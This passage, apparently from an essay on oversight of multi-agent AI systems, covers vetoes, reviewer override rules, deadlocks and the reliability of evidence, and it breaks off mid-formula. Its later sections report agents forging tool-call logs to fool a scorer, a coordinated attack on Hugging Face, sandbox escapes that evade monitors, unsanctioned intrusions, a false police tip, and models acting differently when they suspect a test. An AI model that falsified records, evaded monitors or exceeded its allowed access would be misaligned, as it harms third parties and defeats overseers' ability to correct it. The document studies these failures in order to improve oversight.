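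An agent that can prevent harm may be unwilling to. The sepsis teams included agents that discovered harm and left it for somebody else. Three reviewers who share a blind spot may all approve the same harmful change, and their process would still have three-oversight, because k is the number of agents that could have acted, not the chance that one of them would.

### What each veto costs

Any party that can block harm can usually block good work too. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are bad, and each party with a veto misses 20% of bad changes and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

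| Parties with a veto | Bad changes shipped | Good changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 48 |
| 2 | 2 | 93 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 135 |

The second veto is worth having if shipping a bad change does at least 6 times as much harm as blocking a good one. For the third veto, it must do at least about 27 times as much. A change that could delete customer records may meet that threshold, but a new button colour is unlikely to.

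Vetoes also make it hard for any agent to ensure a good outcome. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes the launch procedure for American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president must authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. Any of the three can prevent a launch, but none can ensure one. This arrangement makes sense when acting by mistake is far worse than failing to act.

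An urgent security fix is different, because failing to release it is also a harm. If the review loop wrongly blocks the fix, no party could have guaranteed its release, since the owner might still have held it if the loop had passed it. Jiang and Naumov find the same gap in the American states where a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency by agreeing. Changing the order of their decisions doesn't close the gap.

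Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows the earlier choices, closing the gap for both answers to a yes-or-no question requires every path to pass through a point where one agent can ensure either answer. They call this arrangement an elected dictatorship. If the owner could ship a change that the review loop had blocked, they would have this power over submitted changes. But the review loop would lose its veto, and the number of agents able to prevent a harmful release would fall from three to two.

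Having several agents who could each have prevented a harm can also be a weakness. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), also by Naumov and Tao, treats shared responsibility as a fault because each agent can blame the others. An owner who wants two-oversight has to accept shared responsibility, since both terms describe the same condition. Making one party answerable for the finished product may reduce the risk of neglect, and the others can keep their vetoes.

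Mohsen and Naumov suggest, as a direction for future work, requiring more oversight for worse harms. The company could require both the review loop and the owner to approve any change that touches customer records, and let minor changes ship once the review loop passes them. The build loop should not decide which changes are minor, because it could then label a harmful change as minor and avoid needing the owner's approval. A fixed rule based on the files and permissions a change affects would be safer.

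## When a reviewer's verdict should be binding

A review loop that can block a harmful change is enough for k-oversight. The owner of the three-loop company could also let the review loop rewrite a change and ship its own version. That would save time whenever the review loop was right, but it would also let the review loop turn a good change into a bad one. How binding a verdict should be therefore depends on the reviewer's mistakes as well as those of the loop it reviews.

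### Six powers, from advice to undoing

A reviewer may be able to advise, delay, reject, replace, stop or undo, listed roughly from the weakest power to the strongest. Most reviewers start with advice, which is not strictly an override because somebody else has to act on it.

| Power | What it does | What the reviewer needs | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Gives an opinion that others may ignore | A reason | Time spent reading it |
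| Delay | Holds a change for a fixed time | A specific suspicion and a deadline | A late release |
| Reject | Sends a change back | An identified fault | Good work blocked or redone |
| Replace | Ships the reviewer's version instead | Evidence of the fault, and that the new version lacks it | A correct change becomes a wrong one |
| Stop | Halts everything a loop is doing | Signs of serious harm, and a safe point to halt | Idle loops and half-finished operations |
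| Undo | Restores an earlier state after a change takes effect | A saved version and a list of what now depends on the change | Loss of good work built on it |

A stronger power doesn't always call for stronger evidence. Let p be the probability that a change is harmful, h the harm that an override would prevent, and c the cost of overriding a good change. The override is worthwhile on average if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

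p > c / (c + h)

Suppose the harm would cost $10,000. If rejecting a good change wastes $500 of work, the reviewer should reject when it is more than about 5% sure of harm. Undoing a release that other work depends on might cost $5,000, which raises the threshold to about 33%. For a ten-minute stop that costs $100, the threshold is only about 1%, provided somebody uses the ten minutes to find and prevent the harm. Stopping a loop halfway through moving a database could cost far more than $100.

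A system can separate a reviewer's verdict from its consequences. In *TRACE* (2026), a system in which agents fill in product catalogues, a judge can pass a proposed value, fail it, or report that confirmation is missing or that the evidence conflicts. A separate policy determines what goes into the catalogue, so the owner can make that policy stricter without changing what the judge's verdicts mean.

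### One review under two rules

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measured how much the rule matters by applying two rules to the same reviews. The reviewers were two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In each task, they saw seven options and a proposal to choose one.

In 96 spatial tasks, seven imaginary parties each had an ideal policy, represented as a point in space, and the options were other points. The chosen policy had to lie within a set distance of one protected party's ideal. The best permitted policy had the smallest weighted total distance from all seven parties' ideals. In 96 portfolio tasks, the options were sets of public projects. A portfolio had to stay within budget and reach enough people in a protected group, and the best permitted portfolio brought the most public benefit.

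Ali gave the reviewers three kinds of proposal for each task: a correct one, which was the best permitted option; a violating one, which broke a limit; and an improvable one, which met every limit but was not the best. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation became the decision whenever a program could read it, though the reviewer could recommend the original proposal. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation became the decision only if the reviewer's record correctly showed that the proposal broke a limit and that the replacement did not. A program checked the record against the task's data.

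The table shows how many percentage points the gate added to the share of decisions that were the best possible, compared with broad override.

| Tasks and reviewer | Correct proposals | Violating proposals | Improvable proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

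On the spatial tasks, broad review changed 85 of the 96 correct proposals to worse ones with each model. The gate kept all 96 and blocked only two improvements with Qwen and six with Mistral. On the portfolios, the reviewers were much better at finding the best option, so blocking their improvements lost 51.0 points with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral.

The rules determine the direction of most of these effects. A gate that acts only on violations can't spoil a correct proposal or improve one that could be better. The experiment shows the size of the effects, which depends on how the reviewers behave.

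The reviewers seem to have been much better at checking a limit than at comparing totals. In an easier spatial test, only one option met the limit, so reviewers only had to find it. Broad review spoiled only 8 of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and 5 with Mistral. In the harder test, making the reviewers write down the total distance for their recommendation did not reliably help. Out of 288 decisions, the number of best possible ones fell from 23 to 17 with Qwen and rose from 24 to 34 with Mistral. However, Mistral's decisions met the limit less often, probably in part because the program could not read 38 of its longer answers.

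### When the gate is worth its cost

Whether the gate helps overall depends on what the reviewer usually receives. Ali writes the expected effect as

Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

where C, V and U stand for correct, violating and improvable proposals. Each π is the share of proposals of that kind, and each δ is the gate's effect on them. Suppose 70% of portfolio proposals are correct, 10% violate a limit and 20% are improvable. With Qwen as the reviewer, the gate gains about 31 points:

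0.7 × 59.4 + 0.1 × (−2.1) + 0.2 × (−51.0) ≈ 31

If only 30% are correct and 60% are improvable, it loses about 13:

0.3 × 59.4 + 0.1 × (−2.1) + 0.6 × (−51.0) ≈ −13

Among portfolio proposals that meet the limits, the gate does better with Qwen if more than 46% are already correct, and with Mistral if more than 68% are. On the spatial tasks, where the reviewers did so much damage, the thresholds are only 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral. An owner therefore can't choose the rule by testing the reviewer alone. If the build loop improves and the reviewer stays the same, the case for broad override gets weaker.

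This formula counts a slightly inferior portfolio and one that breaks a limit as equally wrong. Ali also measured the share of final decisions that met the limits. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, the gate raised that share on the portfolio tasks by 28.5 percentage points with Qwen and 4.2 with Mistral. If breaking a limit is much worse than choosing a slightly inferior portfolio, a gate can be the right choice even when Δ is negative.

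When the models made their own proposals for the spatial tasks, the gate helped one model and slightly hurt the other. Only 8 of Qwen's 96 proposals were correct. Broad review by a second Qwen call fixed two wrong proposals but spoiled seven correct ones, while the gate fixed one and spoiled none. Mistral made four correct proposals. Broad review spoiled all four and fixed six wrong ones, while the gate changed no result. Most of the improvable proposals favoured the protected party more than the task required, which may be a quirk of the prompt, so these shares are weak evidence of what a company's reviewer would receive.

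### Retain, replace or escalate

The original form always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged the reviewers to change something. Ali therefore ran another test on 48 of the spatial tasks, in which the reviewer had to choose one of three actions: retain a proposal that satisfied both duties, replace it only if a named option was better, or escalate if it could not verify the comparison. Only "replace" changed the decision.

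| Proposals (48 of each) | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Retained all 48 | Replaced all 48 with worse options |
| Violating | Made 27 meet the limit | Made 47 meet the limit |
| Improvable | Retained all 48 | Found the best option for 30, but broke the limit in 5 |

The new form stopped Qwen from spoiling correct proposals because Qwen kept most proposals, including 19 violations. Mistral replaced nearly every proposal. Ali's test can't show whether the difference between the models came from the names of the actions, their place in the form or the way each model was trained. Neither model ever escalated, although Mistral was wrong about every correct proposal. An owner who relies on a reviewer to ask for help should first test whether it does.

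Adding the evidence gate to the new form made no difference to Qwen's results. With Mistral, it saved all 48 correct proposals and blocked the five new violations, but it also blocked the 30 improvements. The gate restricts what the reviewer can do whichever model it uses, while the form influences only what the reviewer tries to do, and its effect may change when a provider replaces the model.

Both models are far weaker than the best current ones, and Ali ran them in compressed form on a single Apple computer. Stronger reviewers would probably spoil fewer correct proposals. The tasks are also artificial, with seven options and a known best answer, whereas a software change has countless alternatives and people may disagree about which is best. A gate enforces only written limits, so if the rule about customer data is incomplete, the gate will still protect changes that comply with it.

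Ali recommends evidence gates for duties that can be checked conclusively against a short record, such as those concerning budgets, permissions and the origin of data. Broad override is easier to defend when the goal calls for judgement, few proposals are correct and the reviewer has proved good at improving proposals. A company could combine the two by letting the reviewer fix provable violations itself and sending its other suggestions to a person or a vote, but Ali did not test this combination.

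At the three-loop company, the review loop might find that a change writes customers' passwords to a log. It could replace the change if a fixed test fails on the original and passes on the replacement, and the replacement also passes every test that the original did. If it merely prefers a different design, it should only advise. PROCTOR is more cautious and never lets its AI judge write a patch.

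### AgentCity's three branches

An evidence gate limits one reviewer, whereas Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose dividing power in an economy of agents whose owners may not know or trust one another. Agents would make the working rules, software would carry them out and people would judge what happens.

Agents propose how to divide a job, debate the proposals and vote. The result becomes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party can rewrite). The contract sets out the tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds, which software then enforces. Every agent has a registered human owner, who loses money if the agent misbehaves. Only people can change the basic contracts or the parameters the system uses to evaluate agents.

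A software module called the Guardian freezes an agent without anyone's approval if the agent makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one task, or if the agent's output differs too much from its recent work. Several freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole mission. Software can't lift a freeze, so a human on the Override Panel has to decide whether it was a false alarm, whether the agent may resume with amended instructions, whether another agent should take over, or whether the mission should end.

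The panel can also amend the basic rules and punish owners. Ruan and Zhang recommend seven members, and nobody with an agent in a mission may rule on that mission. Any one member can order an emergency stop, but at least two must sign to clear it.

Another program, the watchdog, monitors the panel for members who approve everything. One of its triggers is more than 20 approvals in a row. If a member correctly approves 85% of cases, the chance that 20 decisions are all approvals is about 4%. If the work is better and the member correctly approves 95%, the chance is about 36%. Careless members would therefore become harder to distinguish from careful ones as the agents improve. Two alerts about the same member freeze the system, and everyone the watchdog has not flagged must agree to lift the freeze.

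False alarms could be disruptive at the Guardian's level too. Ruan and Zhang assume that its test for unusual output wrongly flags 2.28% of normal work. If that were the rate for each task, and errors were independent, a mission of 50 tasks would have a 68% chance of at least one false freeze. The actual chance should be lower, because two scoring models must both flag the output. An attacker could also provoke harmless-looking anomalies until the mission stopped. One proposed defence is to double the 20-minute counting window after each cleared stop. But a longer window catches more freezes, so the next stop becomes easier to trigger unless the threshold also rises.

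AgentCity is so far mainly a design. Ruan and Zhang report small pilot studies that used simplified Python stand-ins for the contracts, and they present all their claims about safety and performance as hypotheses. Their main planned experiment will compare four arrangements with 200 agents, but fixed decision rules will replace the human panel. Even a good result would therefore not show how well people judge a freeze when they are busy or short of information.

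### What a signed log can prove

Each action by AgentCity's panel leaves a signed entry on the blockchain, recording the member, the action, its target, the time and a digital fingerprint of the written justification. If the cryptography is sound, the entry proves that somebody with that member's key authorised the action and that nobody has altered the entry since. It can also show that a second signature is missing. At the three-loop company, a log like this would show whether the review loop had approved a change before it shipped.

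The signature doesn't prove that the decision was right or that the member read the evidence. In *PRIME* (2026), an agent may report a conclusion only if a ledger of completed checks supports it under rules fixed in advance. Anyone with the rules and the ledger can confirm that the conclusion was allowed, without trusting the agent. But both the rules and the ledger could be wrong about the world. Ali's gate has the same limit when the task's data are wrong.

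A log can also prove which program ran without showing that the program is safe. AgentCity checks that a program's fingerprint matches the registered one, so a program that was already malicious when it was registered would pass. Ruan and Zhang estimate that human reviewers would miss a hidden backdoor in a contract 50–70% of the time.

To save money, AgentCity can run in a mode that writes to the blockchain only at checkpoints. Until the next checkpoint, an attacker who controls the surrounding software could change the record. If agents finish one task every two seconds and checkpoints are a minute apart, up to 30 tasks are exposed. People could also approve a harmful mission at every step, and Ruan and Zhang warn that the resulting flawless log could make the mission look legitimate.

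### When two loops can override each other

Suppose the build loop may reinstate a rejected change if it is urgent, and the review loop may undo any change it considers unsafe. At midnight, the build loop ships a fix that the review loop has rejected. The review loop removes it, the build loop reinstates it, and so on. If each reversal takes ten minutes, the loops will have reversed each other 48 times by 8 a.m. Every reversal is within the rules, and a signed log would record them all without ending the dispute.

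Loops can also deadlock, which means each waits for the other and neither can continue. This happens if the build loop waits for a verdict before it runs the full tests, and the review loop waits for the test results before it gives a verdict.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a classic version of the problem. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and keep it, nobody eats. When the agents acted at the same time without talking, the five models deadlocked in 25% to 90% of runs, while agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13%.

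Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the prompt told some agents to reach for the right fork first and the others for the left. Three rounds of discussion before each move also eliminated deadlock, but needed four to five times as many model calls. A single round only reduced the rate to 87%. There were only 20 or 30 runs of each kind, and newer models may do better, but the results show that changing the rules can stop the same model from deadlocking.

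Even with turn-taking, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs, mostly because its agents kept waiting. A loop that defers whenever it is unsure can delay a release as much as one that refuses to yield.

An agent can also undo another's work without intending to override it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which a sub-agent replaced two shared files with versions structured differently. The main agent detected the change and had to reconcile the two designs. The program passed its official test, but the main agent's information about its own work had gone out of date.

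### Settling the conflict

The simplest remedy is a fixed order of authority, like the rule about forks. The owner could decide that the review loop has the final say on security and the build loop on design. The order must not be circular. As with minor changes, the build loop should not decide which changes count as urgent.

Agents sometimes agree by themselves on whose work goes first. In a demonstration of *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents with different owners, two Claude agents wanted to edit the same code, one to fix a security problem and the other to make the design tidier. When asked separately, both said the security fix should go first. This was an easy case, and it doesn't show what happens when each agent thinks its own work is more urgent. Agents may also invent rules that the owner never sees. Ali cites METR, an independent AI evaluator, whose investigation of the attack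 on Hugging Face found that the agents had adopted their own conventions for ownership, holds, vetoes and stops.

Making it easier to stop than to restart prevents the midnight exchange. Either loop could take the fix out of service, but putting it back would need both loops or the owner, much as AgentCity needs two signatures to clear an emergency stop. As with vetoes, each extra party that can stop the work adds false alarms. If three parties each stop the work by mistake on 2% of days, independently, the company loses part of a day about every 17 days. The rule also works only if stopping is safe. If the agents are halfway through moving billing to a new service, a stop could leave both services charging customers.

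Holds need a time limit, and the owner has to decide in advance what happens when it runs out. If the change then ships automatically, the build loop can get past review by waiting, but if it stays blocked, the review loop can stop the change by never responding. The owner could let only minor changes ship, using the same fixed rule as for approvals. AgentCity takes a middle course with freezes by its watchdog. After 72 hours, running missions may finish their current tasks, but no new mission can start.

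Retries also need a limit. In another Claude Code run from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, the main agent kept restarting a stalled assignment with the same brief. AgentCity allows three rounds of repair before it ends a mission. A stricter rule would let a loop reopen a dispute only with evidence not already in the record.

Locking files prevents conflicts, but *CoAgent* (2026) points out that a lock may have to last for an agent's whole task, which blocks everyone else who needs the file. Letting everyone work and checking for conflicts at the end can mean throwing away all of an agent's work. CoAgent instead has the agent judge whether another agent's change affects its plan. A new line in a log file usually doesn't, so the agent can carry on. The agent may judge wrongly, so an owner would still want the combined result tested.

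*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that every action on shared work should declare the versions and assumptions it depends on, and how to handle a conflict. If overrides followed this rule, a review loop's order to undo change 41 would take effect only if the software was still in the state the loop had examined. If the build loop had already repaired the fault, the order would fail and the review loop would have to examine the software again.

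When none of this settles a dispute, someone else has to decide. At the three-loop company, ordinary software could count the reversals. After the second reversal of the same change, it would restore the last version that both loops had accepted, send both loops' evidence to the owner and lock the disputed change until the owner replied. Both loops could carry on with other work in the meantime. An urgent security fix needs a different default, because the last version that both loops accepted still has the vulnerability. The owner could set the software in advance to switch off the vulnerable feature until someone replies.

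## Where the evidence comes from and when it can be trusted

When a dispute reaches the owner of the three-loop company, the build loop's evidence may contradict the review loop's, and the owner has to decide which records to believe. It helps to ask how much each loop could have influenced a record, because a loop that made a mistake or cheated may also have left a misleading account of what it did.

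### Six sources, from most to least controlled

Suppose the build loop reports that a change passed every test. The owner could check this against six sources, listed from most to least under the loop's control.

| Source | The loop's control over it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | Complete | What the loop claims to have done | Omissions and false claims |
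| Written reasoning | Nearly complete | Plans and motives | Missing steps and invented reasons |
| Tool-call log | Low, unless the loop can reach the software that writes it | Which commands ran and what they returned | Gaps, false entries and no sign of purpose |
| Records held by other systems | Low | Effects outside the loop | Each covers only its own part of events |
| Repeated run | Only its behaviour in the new run | Whether the behaviour is a pattern | A model that suspects a test may behave differently |
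| Measured outcome | Only through its effect on the thing measured | Whether the work achieved its purpose | Late results with several possible causes |

A loop's own report is most useful when it is specific enough to check. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model cheated so rarely that peralice at first thought the grader had flagged the few runs by mistake. But comparing the model's report with its code showed that it had reported slightly different numbers from the ones it used, and the difference changed what its solutions did. This check would have been impossible if the model had reported only that its solution worked.

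Written reasoning is often the only direct evidence of why a loop did something. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that this reasoning doesn't have to reflect everything inside the model, as long as a reader can detect what matters, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. But models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the evidence for this. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given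 subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave subjects out without being told to.

The tool-call log is usually more reliable because the harness writes it, not the model. Interpreting it still takes judgement, since a loop may open the same file to fix a bug or to copy an answer. To test how much a monitor can detect from actions alone, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

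Other systems keep records for their own purposes, and a loop may have no information that these records exist. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert there, which didn't depend on anything the model wrote about itself.

Repeating a run can test the explanation for a result as well as the result itself. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would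 harm real people. Anyone who had read only the original reasoning might have thought the attack was an honest mistake.

Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If a loop does something harmful in 5% of runs, 20 reruns have about a 36% chance of missing it.

A measured outcome is the hardest source of evidence for a loop to control, provided the loop can't influence the measurement. Test scores are weaker evidence because a loop can raise them by cheating. AISI uses an AI monitor to count cases of cheating in its own capability tests, and treats the count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. Customers' bug reports are better evidence, but a build loop could still reduce their number by making the report form harder to find.

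When two sources disagree, the owner should normally believe the one the loop controls less, and investigate the disagreement. If the build loop reports a passing test but the test server has no record of a run, then either the server lost the record or the loop's report was false, and both problems would need fixing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct, mostly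 between July 7 and 13.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. Many agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI's set-up made no such check. They put much of their joint effort, including the attack, into learning how to fool this scorer. The agents therefore had a motive to falsify the records that investigators later had to rely on.

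At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and around half did under looser criteria. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the scorer, never a human. They seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, and many discussed the plan openly there. METR isn't sure why. The agents may not have learned to worry about who might read their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on it. If that is right, the update loop at the three-loop company should not score the other loops on what their reasoning contains, since doing so might teach them to hide it.

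### What the investigators could examine

The main evidence OpenAI supplied was a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. METR could check what agents had told one another on the board against what the transcripts showed they had done.

The way OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as their number. METR initially had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how the attack worked, but not what share of the agents on the board took part. After METR pointed out the set's limits, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

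At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false tool-call records, where the log showed one action when the agent had done another. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, such as a harmless command that returned the wrong word. The agents' preparations were also visible in their transcripts, so a reader could tell where a log became unreliable. An auditor who finds such preparations should discount everything after them, even entries that look normal.

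The true share is probably higher, because the AI classifier that found the 96 cases missed several that METR noticed later, including one by the agent that had started the board. Skilful falsification would also be harder to detect. METR argues that if some agents had hidden large-scale changes, there should also be cases of intermediate severity, and it found none. This is reasonable, but it depends on the search having been good enough to find such cases.

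Missing records were more common than false ones. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a reset of its working environment had wiped the latest entries. An unknown number ended early. When OpenAI replaced the affected system on July 6 to fix the problem, it also erased the messages agents had posted on an earlier message board in June. METR saw only one transcript from before July 6.

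### Tracing a hundred messages

To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, every message would have a match. A message could lack a match because OpenAI had not supplied its author's transcript, or because the supplied transcript was incomplete.

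METR concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. Most of the missing activity therefore came from gaps within transcripts, and few agents were missing altogether. With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

The method can only find gaps in the transcripts, because it starts from messages on the board. An agent that communicated somewhere else could be missing from both records. METR found agents using other channels, though its searches suggested that these carried a small minority of the relevant messages. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the same system. If the board held 95% and the transcripts contain 90% of what was on the board, about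 86% of that communication appears in both records.

The agents could have altered the board. OpenAI copied it on July 20, by which time agents had gained enough access to its systems to edit or delete messages fairly easily. METR found attempts to do this but no successes, and thinks a significant change is unlikely. Continuously copying the messages to a place the agents could not reach would have been safer.

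METR also could not repeat the runs. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could question the model or test whether it would behave the same way again.

### A participant as analyst

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents searched the records, counted events, picked out passages for the investigators to read, and wrote well over a thousand pages.

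Some of the analysing agents' errors were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. More troublingly, METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face codebase, with a description that made it look innocent. The analysing agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysing agent, running the same model, to review the case. It made the error worse by replying that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

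The investigators also say they cannot rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it. METR found no specific case of lying but isn't confident it would have noticed one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that the team does not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

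This circularity affects some findings much more than others. An investigator can open the transcript to check a passage that an analysing agent quotes, such as one in which an agent plans to fool the scorer, but has to trust the analysing agent's search when it reports that no agent succeeded in deleting a message. The conclusion that agents cooperated in the attack is therefore much safer than the conclusion that they never did anything worse.

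A different model could have repeated the most important searches, although it might share some of GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots. The investigators could also have planted invented incidents in copies of the transcripts and counted how many the analysing agents reported, as the owner of the three-loop company could do with known bugs. This would measure carelessness better than deception, since a deceptive model might report the planted cases and hide the real ones. Even a very accurate AI auditor has a conflict of interest when it examines its own model's conduct.

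Developers face the same difficulty before a model's release. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used to evaluate them, which could give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own tests.

### What it costs to read everything

METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Speed was as much of a constraint as money. OpenAI at first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on their second visit and 400 million on their third.

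METR says the transcripts are often many millions of tokens long. If the average were 5 million, the full set would be 6.5 billion tokens. A single pass would take nearly three hours at the original rate limit and about 16 minutes at the final one. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years. Nobody had that much time, though METR thinks a careful human who did would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors.

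A small company can't spend this much on one incident, but it can learn a lot from a sample of transcripts. If 1% of transcripts contain a certain problem, reading 50 chosen at random gives about a 39% chance of finding at least one example, and reading 300 gives about 95%. Sampling works best for problems that recur. The owner needs an alarm to catch a single disastrous run, because a sample probably won't include it.

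### Evidence that nobody read in time

METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended, although records describing it had existed from the start. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage at OpenAI, which led to a security investigation and a pause in some evaluations. OpenAI allowed experiments to restart on July 7, and the agents had new message boards the next day.

According to OpenAI's own report, as described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal tool did not raise an alert about unusual account activity until July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own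 agents were responsible. The attack had peaked eight or nine days earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had noticed until they were told, so their records did not help uncover the break-ins.

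That first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had been in storage for about seven months by then.

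Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, because a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing Claude's conduct, so the result has some of the same circularity as METR's.

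In October, Anthropic reported more cases, less serious ones, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

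In July, a Claude model carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the police a false tip through an online form for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The police had the tip all along, but their system filtered it out as spam before any detective read it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police later criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

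Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. A monitor that only compared actions with these prohibitions could have found no violation even if it had checked the transcript the same day. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

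AISI took a similar step after its own incident. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access before resuming them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Real-time monitoring costs more than storing transcripts, so an owner may want to reserve it for loops that can do harm quickly. For other loops, the owner could track the age of the oldest unexamined record. If the update loop changes the company's instructions every night and that record is nine days old, up to nine sets of instructions have gone into use without anyone checking their effects.

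### Models that suspect a test

Even timely, complete records can mislead if the loop behaves differently when it thinks it is being checked. In AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching, so announcing a check can reduce the evidence available to it.

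Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r₁ when it suspects a test and at rate r₂ when it doesn't, and s is the share of runs in which it suspects one. Then

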